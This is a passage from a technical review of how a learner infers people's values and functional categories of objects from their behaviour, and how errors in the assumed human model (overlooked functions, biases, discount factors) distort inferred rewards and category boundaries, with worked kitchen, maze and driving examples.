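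In another experiment, participants predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. Some obstacles touched the ball without affecting which section of the floor it landed in. Participants remembered these obstacles well, although value-guided construal implies that people should ignore them. Across obstacles, memory correlated at −0.65 with the predictions of value-guided construal and at 0.84 with those of the just-in-time account.

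This dispute affects what a learner of categories can infer from an overlooked function. If value-guided construal is right, people overlook only functions that weren't worth the effort of thinking about, so an overlooked function can't have been very valuable at the time. If the just-in-time account is right, people overlook whatever their first idea doesn't lead them to, which could be the best tool available. A learner that wrongly assumed value-guided construal would then underrate that tool.

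The simple form of value-guided construal does not easily explain Duncker's box, because thinking of the box as a support would have solved the problem. In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) add a second penalty, for switching from one simplification to another. They tested this on 377 and then 294 adults, using mazes built from blocks with notches in them. The notches were useless at first, and participants learned to treat each block as a solid obstacle. Many still did so in later mazes, where the notches offered shortcuts.

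What people notice also depends on where things are. da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) found in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* that people who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not those mattered for the route. The effect was strong in some participants and almost absent in others. In a kitchen, people might notice the hooked blade more often if the corkscrew sat next to something they were looking for, even though this would not affect how well the blade opens tins.

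### How an overlooked function loses its value

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what this does to a category. Suppose that the opener and the blade on the corkscrew are both within reach and both worth 2, and that anything worth at least 1 counts as a tin opener. People who think of both tools use each half the time, and people who overlook the blade always use the opener. If people think of the blade on a share $n$ of occasions, they use it for a share $n/2$ of the tins. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and that people always consider both tools then infers

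$$v_{\text{blade}} - v_{\text{opener}} = \ln\frac{n/2}{1-n/2}$$

With $n = 0.2$, the difference is −2.20. If the learner is given the opener's value of 2, it estimates the blade's value at −0.2 and leaves the blade out of the category. The blade would qualify only if people thought of it at least 54% of the time.

A larger margin would not necessarily help. Even if the blade were so good that everyone who thought of it used it, people would use it for only 20% of the tins. The learner would infer a value of about 0.6, which is still too low. If people think of the blade less than 27% of the time, no true value is high enough to get it into the category.

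The choices alone can't reveal the mistake, because a rate of 10% fits a good blade that people rarely think of as well as a poor one that they always consider. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the same ambiguity in robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup might pass a laptop at varying distances, either because they don't care about the laptop or because they are concentrating on the cup. The researchers give the probability of a movement $\tau$ as

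$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attend to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so indifference and inattention look the same.

Asking people can help. In a study with 12 participants, a robot that named the feature it was unsure about and then requested more demonstrations learned a better reward, by about 2% of the range between the worst and best movements. When the robot didn't name the feature, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. The researchers had told participants to care about every feature, so the study shows that naming a feature can redirect people's attention, but not that it can identify people who are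 indifferent to it.

### Walkers who miss a shortcut

Rane and colleagues directly test what happens when a learner ignores construals. They illustrate the problem with someone who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. If the person doesn't know that the building is unlocked, they go to the restaurant, and an observer could easily conclude that they like it better.

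The experiment turns this story into grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Three-by-three blocks of squares stand in the way, and some contain a notch, a lighter square that people can walk through. There were four types of simulated walker, which differed in which goal they preferred and whether they noticed the notches. Each type walked through three mazes.

The hard case is the walker who prefers the pink goal but thinks every block is solid. In one maze, this walker reaches the pink goal by a route that doesn't need a notch. In the other two, the only way to the pink goal is through a notch, so the walker goes to the yellow goal instead.

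Rane and colleagues compared two learners. The standard one inferred only the reward and assumed that walkers planned with the true layout of the maze. The joint learner inferred the reward $R$ together with $\tilde T$, the layout as the walker construed it, from the recorded path $\zeta$:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde T)\,P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)$$

When the walkers noticed notches, the two learners did about equally well. In the hard case, the standard learner inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, because the walker had gone there two out of three times. The joint learner correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink.

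A simplified calculation shows why, and how much the answer depends on prior assumptions. Suppose that walkers choose their preferred goal 95% of the time when they think that they can reach both, that pink and yellow are equally likely to be the favourite, and that the learner considers only which goals the walker reached. If the learner assumes that everyone notices notches, one visit to pink and two to yellow leave a 5% probability that the walker prefers pink. The joint learner's answer depends on how common it thinks overlooking is:

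| Assumed share of walkers who overlook notches | Inferred probability that the walker prefers pink |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 50% | 91% |

A learner that assigns a low but nonzero probability to a walker overlooking a notch can therefore still infer the wrong preference. These numbers are invented, and a real learner could also use the details of the route. For example, if a notch is on the way to both goals, a walker who takes a long detour around it probably hasn't noticed it.

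The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker preferred the pink goal. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

| Walker | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Notices notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Notices notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 70% |

In the hard case, 70% of people answered correctly and 30% made the same mistake as the standard learner. But the instructions had told them that walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that a goal could then seem out of reach. People watching a stranger in a kitchen get no such hint. In the experiments on habit by Gershman and colleagues, participants took account of habit in their predictions mainly when the instructions mentioned it. Fewer than 70% of people may therefore allow for an overlooked function on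 their own.

The joint learner's inferences about preferences correlated at 0.970 with people's answers, compared with 0.757 for the standard learner. Both figures come from only four scenarios, so the rough 95% ranges are wide, from 0.13 to above 0.99 for the joint learner and from −0.75 to 0.99 for the standard one. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the joint learner is closer to human judgement. The hard case is better evidence, because the standard learner's answer there was the opposite of most people's.

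The joint learner also had an easy task, because the walkers noticed either all the notches or none, and the researchers had built both possibilities into the learner. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a real setting has countless features someone might overlook, and that such a simple list of construals would not be enough.

### A limit on lost performance

Rane and colleagues also give a formula for how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. It comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. If $V_{\text{joint}}$ and $V_{\text{standard}}$ are the total discounted rewards that each learner would earn by acting on its conclusions, then

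$$|V_{\text{joint}} - V_{\text{standard}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, $T$ gives the true probabilities of what happens after each action, and $\tilde T$ gives the probabilities in the person's construal. The last term adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities for the action that the person misjudges most. It ranges from 0 to 2.

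The limit rises steeply with the discount factor. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the coefficient of the last term is 90 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9,900 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Viano and colleagues proved that the loss can reach this limit.

But the formula is uninformative about the notches. A walker who mistakes a notch for a wall expects to stay put when they would walk through, so the last term is 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 180. Total discounted reward in such a task can only be between −10 and 10, so no two learners could differ by more than 20 anyway. The formula adds information only if the last term is below about 0.22, as it would be for someone who slightly misjudges the odds but not for someone who overlooks a function.

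The theorem also assumes that the world works as the person expects. This assumption matters when someone overlooks a hazard and runs into it, but not for walkers who avoid notches, because they never find out that they are wrong.

More importantly for functional categories, the formula limits how much reward the learner loses, not how many objects it misclassifies. A learner could misclassify a dozen blocks and lose no reward if its route never went near them, but lose a lot by misclassifying one smoke alarm.

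### Drivers who ignore ice

Overlooking a hazard can produce a different kind of error from overlooking a shortcut. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied simulated drivers who tend to ignore certain objects. They extended value-guided construal with a bias $\lambda_i$ for each type of object, so that a driver in situation $s$ chooses a construal $C$ with probability

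$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\left(VOR(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\right)$$

where $\phi_i(s,C)$ is the number of visible objects of type $i$ in the construal. A negative $\lambda_i$ makes the driver more likely to ignore those objects.

In the grid-like driving task, the reward for reaching the goal is 100. The penalty is 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the journey. Ice carries no penalty itself, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. A driver with an ice bias of −10 usually notices a patch of ice only if doing so is worth more than 11, which is 10 to offset the bias plus 1 for the mental effort. The risk of slipping into a cone lowers the expected reward by 4, so this driver ignores ice between cones. The risk of slipping into a parked car lowers it by up to 80, including the lost reward for reaching the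 goal, so the driver notices ice between parked cars. A driver with a bias of −100 ignores the ice in both places.

The researchers gave a standard learner 100 journeys by a driver with the milder bias. They told it the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting things, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and a separate one for ice between cones. It could also adjust $\beta$, the discount factor and the rate of completely random actions. It still fitted the behaviour badly. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed one and avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because someone who enjoys driving on ice still expects to slip, whereas this driver planned as if the road were clear.

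For categories, how the learner tries to explain behaviour matters as much as how poorly the explanation fits. The standard learner can explain a drive across ice only as noise or as a liking for ice. If it infers a liking, it may put ice, a hazard, in the same category as the things people seek. The poor fit at least gives some warning, which is missing in the corkscrew example because the learner reproduces people's choices exactly. The researchers chose the ice scene to show that the failure is possible, so it is not evidence of how common such failures are.

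A learner with the right kind of human model did much better. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 towards ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 journeys by each. Their method recovered the biases for ice and cones well but had difficulty with parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that drivers attend to parked cars even when they have a strong bias against doing so, so very different biases produce nearly the same behaviour. This is partly reassuring, because a bias that never changes behaviour can't distort a category, but the learner would have little evidence of what such a driver might do if ignoring a parked car seemed less serious.

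The method also worked in more realistic traffic, in ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded road traffic. The biases here concerned how other vehicles were moving, such as whether they were heading towards the driver. For each of 215 simulated drivers, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the biases reliably. The surrounding traffic followed recorded human paths, but the drivers under study were simulated and paid attention to only one other vehicle at a time.

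In both tests, the learner interpreted behaviour using the same human model that had generated it, so the results show what a learner can do with a correct model. The learner also knew the rewards in advance, whereas a learner of functional categories has to find out what people value objects for. There is some evidence that a learner can infer rewards and mistaken beliefs together. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes a method that recovered both for simulated agents searching for food, though these agents also planned in the way the method assumed.

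### The person's category and the object's function

In these experiments, the person can be wrong about an object, and the learner can be wrong about the person. These two kinds of error call for different answer keys. The table separates the two errors for a learner that knows how the objects work and assumes that the person does too.

| Object | What it does | How the person treats it | What the learner may infer |
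|---|---|---|---|
| Block with a notch | Lets people through | As a wall | A passage that the person prefers to avoid |
| Goal behind the block | Gives the person what they most want | As out of reach | A goal that the person does not much want |
| Ice | Makes cars slip | As ordinary road | Something that the person seeks |
| Blade on the corkscrew | Opens tins | As part of a corkscrew | A poor tin opener |

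The person is wrong to group the notched block with walls. A learner that does the same is right about the person's category but wrong about the block's actual function. The person also treats the ice as ordinary road when it is a hazard, but only the learner concludes that people seek it out. The learner is therefore wrong about both the person's category and the ice's actual function.

The category a learner should infer depends on what the learner will use it for. Predicting where the walker will go next requires knowing that the walker sees the block as a wall. Helping the walker also requires knowing that the block has a way through and that the walker wants the pink goal. A single list of categories can serve both purposes only if the walker understands every object correctly.

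The person's own category is also less definite than it seems, because a construal represents one task at one moment, while a category usually lasts longer. Duncker's participants treated the box as a container while they were stuck, but agreed straight afterwards that it could hold a candle. Rane and colleagues treat construals as concepts, which is reasonable for a walker who never notices notches. If someone has only forgotten about the blade on the corkscrew, it would be more accurate to attribute the failure to attention than to how they categorize the corkscrew.

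To find an object's actual function, a learner needs evidence that doesn't depend on how often people think of that function. The learner could examine the object's design, as in the previous section, or record whether each attempt to use it succeeds. If one guest opens a tin cleanly with the corkscrew's blade, that shows the blade can open tins, even if the household has ignored it for years.

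## How far a wrong human model moves inferred rewards

Most of the evidence on how a wrong human model affects inferred rewards comes from four papers published between 2021 and 2024, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hong and colleagues found that inferred rewards become steadily more accurate as the human model improves, but Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make them badly wrong.

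### Treating biased people as noisy

Models of planning usually start from the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a situation to what the best action brings immediately, plus the discounted value of the situation that follows:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. In 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan expressed eight biases as changes to this equation in *Human irrationality*:

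| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noise |
| Probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | Only the most intense moment counts | Neglect of duration |
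| Discounting | A lower factor, a short horizon or a hyperbolic curve | Three forms of short-sightedness |

They simulated people with these biases in 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. After watching up to 30 actions, a learner had to work out which of 64 possible rewards the person had. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave every reward a probability of 1/64 would have a log loss of 4.16.

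Learners that treated biased people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than that. One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes the person plans far ahead infers that the near reward is worth almost as much as the far one.

However, log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a learner gives the true reward a probability of 90% in half of all cases and 0.001% in the other half. Its average log loss is 5.8, worse than if it had ignored the behaviour, even though it is right half the time. So the result is more a warning about overconfidence than evidence that most of the inferences were wrong.

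The learner could recover much of the loss without an exact model. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noise. Even a learner that confused two forms of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, did better than one that ignored myopia.

A bias can make people's preferences easier to infer if it is modelled correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whichever reward they had, so the learner's log loss was 1.38, against 1.39 for guessing. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, it fell to 0.69, because their behaviour depended more on their preferences. All the drivers were simulated, and the learner had an exact model of their bias.

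### When better models guarantee better rewards

In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked whether the error in an inferred reward shrinks as the human model's KL divergence from actual behaviour falls, and proved two theorems, one discouraging and the other encouraging.

The discouraging theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, any human model and any set of recorded actions. There is always some way of behaving that is arbitrarily close to the model and makes the recorded actions the most likely ones, but causes a large error in the inferred reward. That error is at least half the distance between the two most different possible rewards.

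The proof imagines a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that with one particular reward they strongly favour a tiny interval around each recorded action. Suppose there is one such interval, a trillionth of the range of actions wide, and the person favours it a billionfold but otherwise chooses evenly. They still act within it only about 0.1% of the time, so the divergence is about 0.02. An action recorded there would be overwhelming evidence for that reward, but the learner would not know this. The theorem thus needs a bias that fits the recorded data exactly and data that the person would rarely produce, and neither seems likely in practice.

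The encouraging theorem limits the average squared error:

$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,E_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, and $c$ is the minimum downward curvature of an action's log-probability as the reward varies. The theorem requires $c > 0$, which is called strong log-concavity. Under the wrong model, the true reward fits the behaviour worse than the best-fitting reward by at most the divergence. If the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best-fitting reward, the true reward cannot be far from it.

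The theorem is more useful when $c$ is larger. In the kitchen, a learner that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1 has a divergence of 0.07 and infers a difference in value of 3.98 instead of 1.99, so its squared error is 4.0. If the difference can range from −4 to 4, $c$ is about 0.018 and the theorem limits the squared error to 7.6. If it can range from −8 to 8, $c$ drops to 0.0003 and the limit rises to about 400.

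For myopia, Hong and colleagues also limited the average divergence itself:

$$E_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the person's discount factor and the learner's. Together, the two results guarantee that the reward error vanishes as the learner's discount factor approaches the person's. They give little idea of its size, though. For the smoke alarm from earlier, the limit on the divergence is 700, while the actual figure with $\beta = 1$ is about 3.1.

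Strong log-concavity also fails in some ordinary situations. It implies that if people abandon an action as a reward rises, the action will not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is the best choice when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown whether the condition usually holds.

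The experiments were reassuring but limited. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer spot worth 1. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others discounted the future too steeply. The error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. In the spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. The ten human players generally misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error shrank as the human model approached an imitation of these players, and there was no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large error in the inferred location. But the unknown reward was a single number in every test, so the learner had few ways to go wrong.

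### A distance based on decisions

Squared error is an awkward measure of how much two rewards differ. Doubling every reward changes no decision of a perfect planner but can produce a large squared error. Reversing all of a person's preferences produces a tiny one if the rewards are small. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance, which depends on how the rewards rank policies. It takes three steps to calculate:

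1. Some changes to a reward never affect how policies compare. Among all the versions of the reward that differ only by such changes, take the smallest.
2. Divide it by its length, so that only the relative sizes of its parts remain.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the straight-line distance between the results.

In symbols,

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

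where $c(R)$ is the smallest version of $R$. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. If the distance is small, acting on one reward instead of the other can never cost much, and if it is large, there are cases where it does.

In the kitchen example, the two measures can give very different results. If a learner infers a difference of 3.98 between the tools instead of 1.99, the squared error is 4.0 but the STARC distance is 0, because the learner still ranks the opener higher. If it infers −0.02 instead of 0.02, the squared error is 0.0016 but the STARC distance is 1.

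An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate (2023), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a yes-or-no test of whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. For the Boltzmann-rational model, a wrong $\beta$ does no harm, but no other error is safe. If only the best policy has to be right, the model works for any behaviour in which the best action is also the most common one. The household with the old knife met this condition until habit led it to choose that knife more than half the time. By contrast, no error is safe for a learner that assumes people always act optimally.

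The 2024 paper adds that small changes in behaviour can produce the largest possible STARC distance under any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward. If people choose the opener 49.5% of the time instead of 50.5%, the inferred ranking of the tools flips. A researcher could avoid the problem in this example by considering only large enough rewards, but this does not work in general, because a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of parts that never affect a decision.

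### Why a tiny error in the discount factor can be ruinous

Those ineffective parts include potential shaping. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward to

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For a person with discount factor $\gamma$, the additions cancel along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

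The value of every plan that starts at $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the person behaves exactly as before. But a learner with discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ has to split the addition differently:

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\tilde\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (\gamma-\tilde\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets cancels as before. The leftover term acts as an extra reward for reaching $s'$. Because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh the rest of the reward.

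Shaping works like a loan at the person's own rate of interest. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to receiving 90 now and repaying 100 in the next step, since 0.9 × 100 is 90. Attaching this loan to one of two routes therefore does not change which route they take. At a discount factor of 0.95, the repayment costs 95, so the loan loses 5. If the route with the loan is really worth 1 more than the other, a learner with a factor of 0.95 would value it at 4 less. At a factor of 0.901, the loan loses only 0.1, but a loan a hundred times as large loses 10.

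The learner cannot tell from behaviour whether a person's reward includes a loan, or in which direction. Two people can therefore behave identically even though their rewards are almost opposite under the learner's discount factor, with a STARC distance close to 1. Any reward the learner infers must be at least about 0.5 away from one of theirs. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference, however close the learner's discount factor is to the person's. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking, but had left the question open.

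The same is true of errors about what actions lead to. Suppose two people think a button on a drinks machine produces tea half the time and coffee half the time. One values tea at 10 and coffee at −8, and the other values tea at −8 and coffee at 10. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average to both, so they press it equally often. A learner that assumes the button always produces tea infers that tea is worth 1 to each of them. People who overlook a passage or a patch of ice are also wrong about what their actions lead to, so this theorem covers them too.

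### How both conclusions can be right

The most important difference between the two lines of work is which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, while Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward best fits the behaviour, which excludes shaping.

A short calculation connects the two. If $\Phi$ is never larger than $B$ in absolute value, the leftover term is at most $|\gamma-\tilde\gamma|\,B$ in each step. Its total discounted effect is therefore at most

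$$\frac{|\gamma-\tilde\gamma|\,B}{1-\tilde\gamma}$$

With $B = 10$ and a true discount factor of 0.9, this limit is 10 for a learner that assumes 0.95, but only 0.1 for one that assumes 0.901. When the loans have a maximum size, the damage from shaping shrinks as the error in the discount factor shrinks, as in the results of Hong and colleagues.

Restricting the rewards does not remove the ordinary error from misjudging how far ahead people look. The learner in the smoke-alarm example knew the cost and the delay and had to infer only the benefit, so there was no room for shaping. If it assumed a discount factor of 0.601 instead of 0.6, it would infer a benefit of 9.9 instead of 10, but when it assumed 0.95, it inferred only 1.0.

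The result also depends on how distance is measured, and not always in the expected direction. When $\beta$ is wrong, the pessimistic analysis, which uses the STARC distance, finds no harm, while the optimistic one gives a squared error of 4.0 in the kitchen example. The STARC distance therefore suits a researcher who cares about the ranking of tools, but not one who applies a fixed threshold to the tools' values.

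Finally, the encouraging theorem is about an average over the data and situations that a person with the true reward would produce. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, so a single counterexample defeats it. They point out that if the true reward very probably belongs to some restricted set, a guarantee for that set holds with at least the same probability. Neither group set out to measure how often real preferences contain large sums that cancel out. Such preferences seem rare for household objects, so the restricted case is probably the better guide there.

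### Later work on imperfect demonstrators

A good fit to behaviour is not evidence against any of these errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring is exactly what a noisy planner with some reward would do. One such reward is the logarithm of each action's probability. In the kitchen, this is −0.13 for the opener and −2.12 for the knife, which again differ by 1.99. If people are noisy planners, this reward compares policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. It can mislead when either changes, or when somebody reads the numbers as what each object is worth.

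Watching people in several environments can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, because an addition to the reward that doesn't change behaviour in one environment may change it in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses which environments to use. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward.

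They also analysed people who do not quite fit the human model. The loss from acting on the inferred reward has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other reflects how far the people themselves fall short of the best behaviour, and it remains however much data there is. For a wrong $\beta$, the upper limit on this second part grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for an error of 50% as for one of 10%. Skalse and Abate found a wrong $\beta$ harmless because they consider only how the reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues also give credit for varied behaviour, which makes the size of the reward matter.

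The analysis assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains what people do in every environment. This is reasonable for someone who is slightly mistaken about the task, but less so for someone who is myopic, because the inferred value of a smoke alarm depends on the delay before it is useful, and that delay may differ between environments.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behaviour, without modelling noise. They keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits. They prove that this can recover a suitable reward even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, provided that people's different strengths cover enough of the task.

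In one test, simulated people crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a standard learner that treats people as noisy, it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because most people in the pooled data ignored any given portal.

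The method of Kim and colleagues depends on roughly correct limits. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward, and one that is too generous rules out very little. The method also benefits from the fact that the people in the test were ignorant of different things. By contrast, equally myopic households would all neglect their smoke alarms, so watching more of them would reveal nothing new about what the alarms are worth.

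## Whether category boundaries are more or less sensitive than rewards

Category boundaries can be more or less sensitive than rewards to a wrong human model, depending mainly on how far the objects lie from the boundary and whether the error affects all of them equally. The error can double an inferred reward without moving any object across a boundary, or change a reward by a few per cent and push an object out of its category. Without direct experiments, the arguments for each side rely on short derivations, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

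### How a margin protects a category

Suppose that a wrong human model changes every inferred value by at most $e$. Let $v_i$ be the true value of object $i$ for some purpose, $\hat v_i$ its inferred value and $t$ the threshold for membership. If the object truly belongs, with a margin greater than $e$, then

$$\hat v_i \ge v_i - e > t$$

and the learner includes it. The same reasoning keeps out any object that lies more than $e$ below the threshold. Only objects within $e$ of the threshold can change sides, so the share of objects relabelled is at most the share that lies that close.

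When the threshold is the inferred value of a rival object, it can also be wrong by $e$ in the opposite direction, so the margin needed to keep a label safe grows to $2e$. The opener's value is 1.99 higher than the knife's, so its label is safe as long as the learner misjudges neither tool's value by more than 0.99.

The protection depends on how the values are spread. The table gives the largest share of objects that could change category in two sets, both with a threshold of 0. In the first set, the values are spread evenly between −5 and 5. In the second, half the objects cluster around 2 and half around −2, and each cluster follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

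| Largest error in any value | Evenly spread values | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 50% |

When objects' values are clustered away from a category threshold, small errors change few of their categories, but many objects change category once the error approaches the cluster's distance from the threshold. Rewards are sensitive even to small errors, because an error of 0.5 shifts a value by 0.5 wherever that value lies.

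A limit on the largest error is a strong requirement, but the encouraging theorem by Hong and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee by limiting the expected squared error. If the squared errors of all the objects add up to $S$, then at most $S/m^2$ objects can be off by more than $m$, for any $m$. The number relabelled is therefore at most the number within $m$ of the threshold plus $S/m^2$. With 100 objects, a total squared error of 4 and nothing within 1 of the threshold, the learner misplaces at most four objects. So where the theorem's conditions hold, categories with clear margins also become more accurate as the human model does. Hong and colleagues suggest that future work could measure errors between classes of equivalent rewards. A functional category defines such a class, which contains all the rewards that put the same objects above the threshold.

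Skalse and Abate proved a result that applies to categories more directly, because it holds for any measure of distance between rewards, including the share of objects that two rewards classify differently. The result requires that rewards which produce the same behaviour under the human model also produce the same categories. The learner is then guaranteed to infer the right categories exactly when, for every reward under consideration, people behave as the human model would predict for some reward that produces the same categories. In the household with the old knife, for example, members with a habit share of 0.3 choose as people without the habit would if the opener's advantage were smaller, and that smaller advantage still picks out the same tool. The requirement fails if rewards can contain the loans described earlier, because two rewards can then produce identical behaviour but classify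 different objects as valuable.

A large margin from the threshold also does little to prevent misclassification when the error grows with the true value. In the corkscrew example, if people think of the blade on only a fifth of occasions, its inferred value stays below the threshold however good the blade is.

### Errors that affect every object equally

In the kitchen example, doubling the learner's $\beta$ halves the opener's inferred advantage over the knife but leaves its label alone. The same holds whenever the wrong model stretches and shifts every value in the same way, so that $\hat v_i = a v_i + b$ with $a > 0$. For any two objects,

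$$\hat v_i - \hat v_j = a\,(v_i - v_j)$$

The shift cancels when one object's reward is subtracted from another's, and the stretch cannot change the sign of the difference, so any rule that depends only on which of two objects is better gives the same answer as before. The size of the reward is still wrong, which matters to someone deciding whether a better opener is worth its price.

A fixed threshold $t$ removes this protection. When the learner's $\beta$ is twice the true one, every object with a true value between $t$ and $2t$ drops out of the category, which for a threshold of 1.5 means everything between 1.5 and 3. When the learner's $\beta$ is half the true one, everything between 0.75 and 1.5 is wrongly included. A researcher could avoid both mistakes by expressing the threshold as a choice rate. At $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 1.5 over the knife corresponds to people choosing the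 tool 82% of the time. A rule based on that 82% does not depend on $\beta$, though it still depends on habit, which changes the choice rate.

Errors from misjudged myopia cancel only when the learner compares objects whose benefits take equally long to arrive. With the discount factors from the smoke-alarm example, 0.6 for the person and 0.95 for the learner, the learner infers only a tenth of the true value of any benefit that takes five steps to arrive. It can still rank smoke alarms against each other. But it infers 63% of the benefit of a door lock, which arrives after one step, so an alarm would have to be 6.3 times as beneficial as a lock for the learner to rate them equally.

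### Small errors with large consequences

The arguments so far favour categories. The comparison changes when someone has to act on the results. Consider a helper who fetches the object with the highest inferred value. If the best object is $b$ and the helper fetches $j$, then

$$v_j \ge \hat v_j - e \ge \hat v_b - e \ge v_b - 2e$$

The person therefore loses at most $2e$, so a small error in the values causes at most a small loss.

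This limit does not apply to a helper who knows only the category. Suppose an opener is worth 10, a spoon is worth 0.9 and the threshold is 1. If the learner overrates the spoon by 0.2, the spoon joins the category. A helper who picks a member at random then loses 4.55 on average, while a helper who knows the inferred values still fetches the opener and loses nothing. The error does harm only because the category leaves out those values. Rewards do worse than categories when an error reorders similar objects within a category, as when the opener and the hooked blade swapped places in the earlier example.

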